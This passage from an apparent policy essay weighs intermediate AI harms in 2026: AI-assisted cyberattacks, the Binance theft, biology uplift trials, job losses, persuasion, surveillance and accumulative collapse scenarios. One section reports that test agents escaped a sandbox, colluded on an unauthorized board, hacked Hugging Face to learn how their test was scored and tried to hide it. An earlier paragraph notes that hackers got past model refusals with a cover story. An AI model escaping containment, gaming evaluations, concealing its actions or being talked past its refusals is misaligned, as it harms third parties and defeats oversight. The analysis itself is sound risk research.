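These campaigns fit Carlini's prediction that attacks would spread once they no longer needed much human labor. They also show that some defenses still work. The operator with 12 agents found 489 targets at 45 Thai universities but took data from only three universities. Commercial models helped build the system but refused to do the hacking, which forced the operator to use weaker models. The espionage group got around similar refusals with a cover story. Safeguards inside models therefore seem to make attacks harder, but they don't reliably prevent them.

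### The surge of October 2026

Security companies nicknamed October 2026 "Black October". Reuters asked 16 firms about it, and many reported 30% to 100% more breaches, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. Compared with October 2025, Kroll recorded 72% more incidents, LevelBlue 60% more and Booz Allen Hamilton 27% more. Sygnia, an Israeli firm, said attacks had tripled. On October 29 alone, it turned away as many victims as it had from January to June.

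But Sophos and Huntress, also in the survey, saw about as many incidents as a year earlier. Rapid7 saw 41% more, but its number of severe incidents stayed level, and one of its vice presidents was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. All these companies sell protection against hackers, so those that played down the surge were speaking against their commercial interest.

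Some of the numbers may also count the same victim more than once. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches. But a victim that one firm turns away presumably calls another, so requests can rise much faster than break-ins when every firm is busy. Counts of incidents that a firm handled are more reliable. A measure that doesn't depend on these requests also rose. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reports that attackers exploited more than 20 previously unknown software flaws in August 2026, compared with about eight a month a year earlier.

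The timing makes AI a likely cause, and some cases link it to attacks more directly. According to Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*, CrowdStrike found a group, allegedly working for Chinese intelligence, using an AI tool to break into government agencies and companies. The tool was made to help web developers find weaknesses in their own software. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that the British prime minister said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI, and that Canada's government blamed AI attacks for damage to its own systems. The damage in Britain seems to have been limited, since TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that no personal data appears to have been compromised.

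None of these reports gives total losses, so the surge can't be placed on the severity scale. More incidents at the same severity would mean more total harm, but they wouldn't amount to a single disaster. But the shortage of responders could make individual attacks worse. Response firms are serving customers with existing contracts first, and an intrusion that an expert could have contained in a day may do much more damage if no expert is free for a week.

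Defending against AI-assisted attacks can also disrupt services. On October 21, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. In November, outages hit Microsoft services, banks and US air traffic control. TechRadar attributes them to organizations rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI-assisted attackers. If that is right, AI is raising the chance of another outage like the one that began with an update from the security company CrowdStrike. Over time, AI searches for flaws might favor defenders, since attackers can't use a flaw once it is fixed. The danger is greatest while attackers can find flaws faster than hospitals and power companies can repair them.

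### A $6.3 billion theft

On October 29 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The theft was more than four times the previous record, the $1.5 billion stolen from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI attributed the Binance theft to a North Korean state hacking unit, and the sister of North Korea's leader rejected the accusation.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) gives the company's account of the theft. In June an engineer tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had learned about his role and his colleagues. In September they posed as recruiters and got another employee to download a malicious "assignment". On October 20 they used that employee's computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of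 two more engineers' devices. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to begin the theft.

Binance said it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which leaves roughly $3.45 billion. Either figure is well within level 4. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that the company promised to cover the loss itself, so its customers should lose little. But a theft of this size is still a disaster by ordinary public policy standards.

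AI's contribution is much harder to estimate. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in an interview summarized by UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* that a language model wasn't needed for the other parts of the attack, which included the fake recruiter, the malicious file and permissions that were too broad. The hackers might have reached the two engineers' devices some other way, in which case AI added nothing. But if, for illustration, the AI tool raised the theft's chance of success by just 2 percentage points, AI would account for $126 million of expected loss, enough for level 4 by itself.

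The AI tool belonged to the victim, so restricting hackers' access to powerful models would not have prevented this use of it. Tighter limits on what the tool could access inside Binance might have done so.

A smaller theft shows how loosely people can attribute harm to AI. The Canadian company Coinkite used AI to review the software in its Coldcard devices, which store bitcoin. The review missed a flaw that thieves used to steal more than $100 million. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), an entry in an international database, classes this as harm involving AI. But the AI didn't create the flaw, and it made the theft more likely only if Coinkite relied on it instead of a review that would have found the flaw.

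### Biological weapons

An engineered outbreak could kill far more people than any of these attacks. Advocates of AI safety often worry that a chatbot could guide someone with no training through making a dangerous virus. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that accurate information about pandemic pathogens is already on the internet, and that a lack of information may not be the main obstacle. Laboratory work also takes practical skill, which a written test of an AI model doesn't measure.

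In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues put 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 76 to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

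The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used as a research tool. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The difference was far from statistically significant.

The AI group did better on smaller measures. For example, 68.8% of its members succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with no effect, a small hindrance or more than a doubling.

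The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

When the possible harm is this large, the trial's wide interval leaves a government unable to tell how much added harm to plan for, if any. The earlier figures for COVID-19 implied a 1% yearly risk of a pandemic costing the United States $16 trillion. Purely for illustration, we can assume that deliberate attacks made up a tenth of that risk, and that AI multiplied attackers' success by the same factor as it did success on a typical task in the trial. With a factor of 1.42, AI would add about $6.7 billion of expected harm a year. At the top of the interval it would add about $26 billion, and at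 the bottom it would reduce expected harm by about $4 billion.

Anthropic's assessment of a newer model is more worrying, though it concerns different people. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

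The trial and the company's assessment are compatible, because a well-resourced group already has trained people and equipment and could benefit from advice that a novice couldn't carry out. The trial tested models that are now more than a year old, on people who mostly failed with or without them, so it provides little evidence about what the models of 2026 can do for novices or experts. The company's assessment covers a recent model, but a company's judgment of its own product is weaker evidence than a randomized trial with independent scoring. A trial with 2026 models and participants who have some laboratory training would narrow this gap in the evidence.

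Even a clear result from such a trial would cover only some of the steps needed to cause an outbreak. An attacker would also have to choose a dangerous pathogen, obtain it, release it effectively and avoid detection. Defenders could intervene at several of these steps, for instance by screening orders for genetic material.

### Agents that nobody told to attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. It ran them in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. SlashGear reports that they exploited previously unknown flaws and tried to hide what they had done.

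METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. SlashGear says the attack was meant to get the answers to the test, but according to METR, it seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

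The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper oversight.

The six steps don't fit this case well. Kapoor and colleagues designed them for deliberate misuse and left out scenarios in which AI takes over. OpenAI intended no attack on Hugging Face, so there is no human attacker whose earlier tools could serve as a comparison, and the comparison has to be with ordinary software that gets out of control. That is an old problem. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself across the early internet much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of computers. NotPetya also spread far beyond Ukraine. But those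 programs repeated fixed instructions, while OpenAI's agents found a target that nobody had given them and worked out how to get in.

The known damage was small compared with NotPetya's. There are no known deaths or losses near $100 million, so the incident probably belongs at level 3 or below. The failure of the safeguards was much more serious. The sandbox failed to contain the agents, the agents weren't isolated from one another, and OpenAI didn't find the cause through its monitoring until a week after the attack had ended.

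### Has AI caused a severe disaster yet?

A skeptic might object that for all the alarm, no AI incident has reached the severe level. The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Known damage | Level | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Over $10 billion | Top of 4 or above | None |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | At least $5.4 billion | 4 | None |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A handful of break-ins, no loss figure | Unclear | Most of the work, under human direction |
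| Campaign with 12 agents, 2026 | Stolen personal and medical data, no loss figure | Unclear | Most of the labor, under one person's direction |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | One company's servers breached, no loss figure | Probably 3 or below | The whole attack |
| Coldcard theft, 2026 | Over $100 million | Bottom of 4 | A review that missed a flaw |
| Binance theft, 2026 | $6.3 billion, of which $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted | 4 | One step among several |

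The Binance theft was severe and AI played a part in it, so the objection is out of date if harm is measured only in money. But the evidence still supports a narrower objection, that AI has not yet been the main cause of a severe disaster. AI's part was small or doubtful in the incidents with the largest losses, and the known losses were much smaller in those where AI did most of the work. None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone.

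Capable AI agents have existed for only a year or two, so the absence of a disaster so far is very weak evidence that the risk is low. A common rule of thumb in statistics is that if something hasn't happened in *n* years, its yearly chance could still be as high as about 3/*n*. In the earlier cost-benefit example, a measure costing $100 million a year was worth having if the yearly chance of a disaster with 100,000 deaths was above 1 in 7,100. Showing that the chance is lower than that would take about 21,000 years without such a disaster. Nobody can wait that long, so any useful estimate has to draw on other evidence, including smaller incidents.

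*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how small, concrete examples of each risk might grow into catastrophes. An incident that might lead to a catastrophe can still be poor evidence of how likely the catastrophe is. A stolen car might be used in a terrorist attack, for example, but the number of car thefts is a poor guide to the risk of terrorism. A small incident is good evidence about a disaster only if the two share most of their causes and little prevented the incident from becoming the disaster.

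How much these incidents should worry people also depends on why the damage stayed small. Binance says it blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, and commercial models refused to hack for the operator with 12 agents. Those defenses worked, which should make people somewhat less worried about similar attacks. At Hugging Face the safeguards failed, and the damage seems to have stayed limited partly because the agents were pursuing a test score. Nobody designed that as a protection, and it might not limit an agent with a different task.

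Incidents like this can still improve estimates of the yearly chance of a disaster from escaped agents, which is roughly the number of escapes a year multiplied by the chance that any one of them ends in disaster. Before July 2026 both numbers were guesses. If such escapes now happen about once a year, the $100 million measure would be worth its cost as long as more than 1 in 7,100 of them would kill 100,000 people. The Hugging Face intrusion gives no direct way to measure the chance that an escape ends in disaster, which depends on what the agents can reach, how fast people notice and whether anyone can shut them down. Researchers can test each of these factors without waiting for another escape.

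## Harms that accumulate: errors, job losses, manipulation and concentrated power

A break-in or an outbreak attracts attention because it happens all at once. Other AI harms could be as large without any event that anyone would call a disaster. Carlini gives the example of a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people. If 250 million people shared it equally, each would lose $4.

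Few people would notice an extra $4 on a bill. Almost nobody would sue over it, because filing would cost more than they could win. The company might not notice the error either, since it learns about many of its mistakes from complaints.

Ordinary software can overcharge people too, but AI could take over many more decisions, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. When ten thousand clerks handle bills, some charge too much and others too little, so their errors partly cancel out. A flaw in one model can push every bill in the same direction. Carlini adds that people usually speak up when a job is too hard for them, while a model will attempt it anyway without warning that it has failed. Once someone finds a flaw in a model, though, the developer can correct every copy at once.

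Cost-benefit analysis would add up the losses. At $14.2 million per death, $1 billion is equivalent to about 70 deaths. Many people would find it strange to treat 250 million trivial losses as equal to 70 deaths, and philosophers disagree about whether doing so is a mistake.

### Do small losses add up morally?

Derek Parfit wrote about harms too small to notice. He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom tortures one victim by turning up a machine in a thousand tiny steps. They then change their method, and each presses a button that turns up all thousand machines by one step. Every victim still ends up in agony, although no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly because of what they all do together.

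Automated errors can work the same way. If 500 employers use the same screening software and it wrongly rejects the same applicant, no single rejection does much damage, but together they can keep her out of work. On Parfit's view, the 499 other chances she had don't excuse any one employer. But each of Parfit's victims suffers terribly, and nobody suffers terribly from losing $4. His argument adds up small harms to the same person, so it doesn't settle whether small harms to different people add up.

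T. M. Scanlon resists that kind of addition in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, equipment at a television station has fallen on a worker named Jones and is giving him painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks it must do so however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's. He compares complaints one person at a time, so the viewers' smaller complaints can't add up to outweigh Jones's. He allows that numbers can matter when the complaints are about equally serious.

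Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that enough headaches can outweigh a death. One death seems less bad than a million people each losing both legs. Those injuries seem less bad than a much larger number of slightly milder ones, and so on down to headaches. If every step is right, and the comparisons carry over from one step to the next, one death is less bad than some enormous number of headaches. Norcross also noted that people accept speed limits that save drivers time, though lower limits would save lives. Someone who agrees with Scanlon can reply that every driver gets both the convenience and a tiny share of the danger, while Jones gets nothing from the match.

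Scanlon's view condemns a thief who takes $4 from each of 250 million people as readily as Norcross's does, because the thief has no serious claim to keep the money. The two views differ when preventing the small losses would badly hurt someone. Suppose a bank's AI filter saves 250 million customers $4 each but wrongly freezes the accounts of 500 people for a month, and some of them can't pay their rent. Norcross could accept this if the total savings were large enough. On Scanlon's view, each of the 500 has a much stronger complaint than any customer who would lose $4, so the bank would need to restore their access quickly or give up the filter.

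An average can also hide how a loss is distributed. The same $1 billion could come from 25,000 people, one in 10,000 of the 250 million, losing $40,000 each. That would be serious even if trivial losses spread across many people don't add up to a serious harm.

### Errors in automated decisions

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused many losses large enough to matter on either view. Starting in 2016, the government used software nationwide to check what welfare recipients had earned. Its tax records often showed only a yearly total, so the software spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$26,000 in the half-year after she stopped claiming benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she had truthfully reported no income. The government demanded money back unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

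According to the Federal Court of Australia, which approved a settlement in 2021, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and had collected about A$751 million of it. Both sums exceed US$100 million, which puts them within the working range for intermediate risk. Two mothers later told a royal commission that they linked their sons' suicides to the scheme.

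Before the scheme, officials checked about 20,000 such cases a year by hand. The automated system could send about that many letters in a week. The scheme shows how a bad rule can do far more damage once nobody has to apply it case by case.

But Robodebt is weak evidence about AI, because the software did arithmetic that a spreadsheet could do. People chose the rule and kept it despite warnings. A modern AI model that could read payslips might have made fewer mistakes. The marginal risk of AI in such decisions depends on how its errors compare with those of the clerks or older software it replaces, and on how many more decisions organizations automate because automation is cheap.

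Carlini's own examples are AI systems that screen tenants and job applicants. The comparison is hard to make for these systems because rejected people often can't find out why. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the systems work well.

### Jobs

Payroll records provide some of the best evidence that AI may be reducing employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly data on 3.5 to 5 million US employees at firms whose payrolls are handled by ADP. They ranked occupations by *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

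Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

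The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, even though young workers also left their jobs at a lower rate. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their work. This is what one would expect if AI were doing work that firms used to give to beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless describe their findings as early signs and make no claim to have measured AI's effect. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Their other results depend heavily on what they adjust for. The table compares young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth:

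| Adjustment | Gap in growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
| Remote work, college degrees and interest rates | 8, not statistically significant |

The adjustment for education is hard to interpret. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect.

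In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not qualify as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

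The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. A graduate who hoped to write software but works in a shop is missing from the programmers' payroll, yet she isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also rely on a national household survey that, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is too imprecise to track young workers in exposed occupations. Their result is therefore good evidence against a large wave of graduate unemployment but weaker evidence against a smaller loss of good first jobs. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) similarly found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, with at most a slight effect on overall unemployment.

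The main rival explanation is remote work, which makes it harder for managers to train beginners. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimates that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic, according to The Daily Upside. The Harvard economist David Deming makes a similar argument in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) and says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. But in the payroll data, adjusting for remote work alone narrows the gap only from 18 points to 15, and the gap has kept growing since.

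Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who on average expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced workers. The researchers also asked them to imagine needing extra capacity for entry-level work, and randomly described that work as standardized or complex. Managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone when the work was complex, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. These are intentions and forecasts, so they don't show that AI has already replaced anyone, but they suggest that the tasks matter more than the worker's age. Rost and Stephany also ask how firms will train the experts they still want if AI does the work beginners used to learn from.

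The harm could be large even if AI doesn't explain most of the gap. If AI cost 10,000 young people $10,000 each in pay over a year, the total would be $100 million, the lower limit of the intermediate range. Some of that money would go to lower prices or higher profits, so society as a whole would lose less and might gain. But those benefits would mostly go to other people, and on Scanlon's view, slightly cheaper goods for millions don't outweigh a young person's failed career.

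### Manipulation

AI could also influence opinion through individual conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, with 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a person, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to.

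The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

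AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect, and counting only the accurate claims made the prediction worse. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was wrong.

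Most of the effect faded, though. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations.

An effect of 1.9 points could still matter if it reached enough people. Talking to a million people for 14 minutes each, the median in the policy experiments, takes about 233,000 hours, or over 100 years of full-time work for one canvasser. Many copies of a model could do it in a day, but each person would still have to give up 14 minutes, and the researchers had to pay their participants to do that. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

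Persuasion isn't necessarily harmful either, as the donations to Save the Children show. It does harm when it spreads falsehoods or gives one group unfair power over everyone else. If both sides in an election used equally good models, the effects might largely cancel out, but the companies that built the models could still decide which positions the models would argue for. The experiments provide strong evidence that AI can persuade people, but their evidence that it has already damaged any democracy is weak.

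### Concentrated power and surveillance

A government usually needs many people to help it control its citizens. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees in 1989, in a country of about 16 million, and even more informants. Such people cost money and may disobey. On October 9 of that year, about 70,000 protesters marched through Leipzig. Many of them feared a massacre, but the security forces stood aside, and the government fell soon afterward.

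Carlini suggests that an autocrat typically has to keep perhaps 10% to 20% of the population satisfied, and that obedient AI systems could reduce that share to a tiny fraction by taking over work such as administration and law enforcement. He says the subject is well outside his expertise.

AI could also let governments enforce every minor law. Most people occasionally drive too fast or with a broken tail light, and the police ignore nearly all of it because they have more important things to do. If AI could record every offense, a hostile government would have a pretext for punishing almost anyone. Mistakes would add to the harm. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 3,000, that would be 110,000 people in a country the size of the United States.

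This kind of surveillance fits Parfit's example better than the $4 loss does. A single camera image or purchase record reveals little about a person, so each company that shares one can say it has done no harm. A system that combines thousands of them may reveal the person's religion, illnesses and friends.

There are several reasons for doubt. Human refusal has often failed to stop brutal governments, because they found enough willing staff. AI systems can also refuse, as commercial models did when a hacker asked them to attack organizations, but a government with its own model could train it to comply. A ruler still needs people to make arrests and guard prisons, at least until robots can do those jobs.

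No experiment can measure how much AI has weakened these limits, and the available estimates are opinions. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance that centralized power leads to a catastrophic outcome within five years at more than 10%, even with practical countermeasures. The researchers warn that such numbers summarize beliefs, not measured frequencies. For now, the case rests mainly on the mechanism, which is plausible enough to justify restrictions on automated surveillance but gives no reliable estimate of the expected harm.

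### Are the causes too tangled?

Critics can object that nobody knows how much of these harms AI caused. Its effect on young workers, for example, is disputed because remote work, interest rates and AI all changed the labor market within a few years. If researchers with millions of payroll records can't separate their effects, a government is unlikely to manage it.

Researchers can estimate the total harm from AI even when they are unsure whether it caused the harm in individual cases. Doctors usually can't prove that smoking caused a particular patient's lung cancer, but they can compare cancer rates among smokers and nonsmokers. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is less reliable, because firms that adopt it may already differ in other ways. An agency could avoid this problem by introducing an AI system in randomly chosen offices first and comparing their error rates with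 those of the remaining offices.

How much certainty a government needs also depends on the measure. Help for young people who can't find a first job is useful whether AI or remote work is to blame. A tax that makes AI companies pay for lost jobs would be hard to justify without a fairly good estimate of how many jobs AI had eliminated. The objection is therefore much stronger against measures that assign blame than against measures that help people who need work.

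### Doesn't existing law cover this?

Another objection is that most of these harms are already illegal. Consumer law forbids deceptive charges, and anti-discrimination law applies to an employer whether a person or a program rejects the applicant. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed older job applicants to pursue a collective age-discrimination claim against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. Robodebt also ended in court, where the Australian government conceded in 2019 that a debt calculated by averaging was unlawful. It later refunded the money.

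For errors and fraud, the objection is largely right about what the law says, but someone must have a reason to enforce it. The Australian concession came about three years after the national launch, and only because someone with a debt of thousands of dollars had a reason to sue. People who lose $4 each have no such reason. A *class action*, in which many victims sue together, can solve this problem, but many American consumer contracts prevent it by requiring customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator.

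Existing law helps much less with jobs. Federal law makes large US employers give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but it doesn't require notice from a firm that stops hiring beginners. The main federal law against age discrimination protects only people aged 40 and over, so a 22-year-old can't use it. Laws against manipulation are also limited, since misleading political persuasion is usually legal. Surveillance law can restrain a government only while courts and officials are willing to enforce it.

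When the law already forbids a harm, a government may need better inspection more than new rules. For example, a consumer agency could open test accounts with companies that use AI for billing and check every charge, which could let it find a $4 error without waiting for a customer to complain.

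## How lesser harms relate to existential risk

Some researchers think that enough lesser AI harms could together end civilization. If they are right, there are two reasons to prevent these harms, because they hurt people and because they could lead to something far worse. The intermediate case relies only on the first reason. The two are easy to confuse because both are reasons to prevent the same events.

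Suppose an AI-assisted outbreak would kill two million people and, for illustration, would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of setting off events that kill everyone. If only people alive today count, that chance adds about 800,000 expected deaths to the two million. If future people also count, and there could be 10^16 of them, Bostrom's most conservative figure, it adds a trillion. The two million deaths then hardly affect the total, which depends almost entirely on the value of future lives, a very long future and the invented 1 in 10,000. The intermediate case is meant to avoid those assumptions. Even the smaller figure of 800,000 requires a probability of extinction, which many skeptics dispute.

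People's reasons for caring about lesser harms also affect which ones they prioritize. Fraud costs a great deal of money but seems unlikely to bring down civilization, so someone who cared about lesser harms only as steps toward collapse would mostly ignore it. They would worry more about a false rumor that caused no direct losses but made two nuclear powers distrust each other.

Toby Ord uses the term *existential risk factor* for something that may not be an existential catastrophe itself but makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them to build and use worse weapons. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) propose that AI could be such a factor without ever matching human intelligence. If the United States and China see AI as a race, for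 example, they may neglect safety, invest in autonomous weapons and find it harder to cooperate against other dangers.

This argument assumes little about AI, but it depends on strong assumptions about value. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen follow Bostrom in treating even a tiny chance of existential catastrophe as extremely important. Someone who disagrees would need another reason to care about AI's effect on great-power rivalry, and an obvious one is that a war would kill millions of people.

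### A collapse in seven steps

Kasirzadeh calls the usual account of AI catastrophe the *decisive* hypothesis. In it, a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, causes an abrupt disaster. In Bostrom's best-known example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips kills people so that they can't switch it off, then turns their bodies into paperclips.

Her alternative is *accumulative risk*, in which many lesser harms together weaken society until a shock causes irreversible collapse. This could happen without any superintelligent AI system. She compares the process to climate change, where emissions that seem minor individually add up to a serious problem.

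Her illustration takes place in 2040. AI runs much of daily life, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Then the crisis begins:

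1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents and leaves billions of people without electricity.
2. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable.
3. The economic damage leads to protests and riots.
4. Years of disinformation have divided people so badly that they can't work together to restore order.
5. Small faults in AI systems become serious under the strain and disrupt hospitals and communications.
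6. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
7. Civilization collapses, perhaps permanently.

The early steps of Kasirzadeh's scenario have some support from history. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. The scenario requires a far larger and probably much longer blackout. Her claim that a weakened society suffers more from the same shock is plausible. New York City was in deep financial trouble in 1977, when a blackout of about a day led to widespread looting, while a much larger blackout in 2003 led to very little.

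The step from war and disorder to permanent collapse is the weakest in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Kasirzadeh says that recovery would be extremely challenging, but nothing in the scenario would stop survivors from rebuilding. The deadlier pathogens might kill enough people to make rebuilding much harder, but they are only part of the background in 2040 and play no role in the final sequence.

She considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the worldwide economic disruption from COVID-19 showed. That explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would last. World output, for example, was back above its 2019 level by 2021. A better answer might be that if every country collapses at once, none can help the others recover, the way the United States helped Western Europe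 after 1945. Even then, countries might still recover slowly without help.

The accumulative hypothesis doesn't depend on all seven steps happening in a row, which is unlikely, because other sequences could lead to the same result. However, every sequence has to end in a permanent collapse. If, for illustration, only one global collapse in 1,000 were permanent, then even a certain collapse would bring just a 1-in-1,000 chance of existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think her hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but both could be very improbable even if they are equally plausible. She wants researchers to test her hypothesis with computer simulations.

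She also allows for a weaker version of her view, in which the accumulating harms are catastrophic but not existential. If the story stops at step 6, it is still one of the worst disasters in history, and people can work to prevent it without having an opinion about step 7.

### Harms that make each other worse

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, develops a similar idea but says more about how the harms would interact. A *polycrisis* is a group of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. He assumes that no one actor dominates the world at first, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit, which excludes the paperclip story. His model then makes three claims:

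- AI will cause several distinct harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, unemployment and inequality.
- These harms will interact and become much worse than they would have been in isolation.
- The combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Some interactions involve only two harms. Hackers might steal and spread the knowledge needed to make a weapon, or people embittered by inequality might be more willing to believe propaganda. Bales puts more weight on a general mechanism, in which a society loses its ability to deal with problems. Inequality could produce a group of ambitious people who can't get into the elite and try to overthrow it with the support of an angry public. Repeated emergencies could use up money and staff. The rich might not press for solutions because private hospitals and gated communities protect them,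 and disinformation could prevent people from agreeing that a problem exists.

This mechanism has some support on a smaller scale. Bales notes that Britain's health systems had little spare capacity at the peaks of the COVID-19 pandemic, so a second emergency would have been harder to handle. But harms can also interact in helpful ways. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and that AI might make governments more capable. He concentrates on harmful interactions because he is looking for ways things could go badly wrong, as NASA does before a space mission. That is a sensible way to find dangers, but it can't show whether the harmful or the helpful interactions would be stronger.

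Interactions between harms also matter to people who have no view on existential risk. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 500 people and an outbreak would kill 10,000 if they happened in different years, but together they would kill 16,000. An estimate that treats them separately misses 5,500 deaths. The intermediate case should include those deaths, which doesn't require judging whether civilization would recover.

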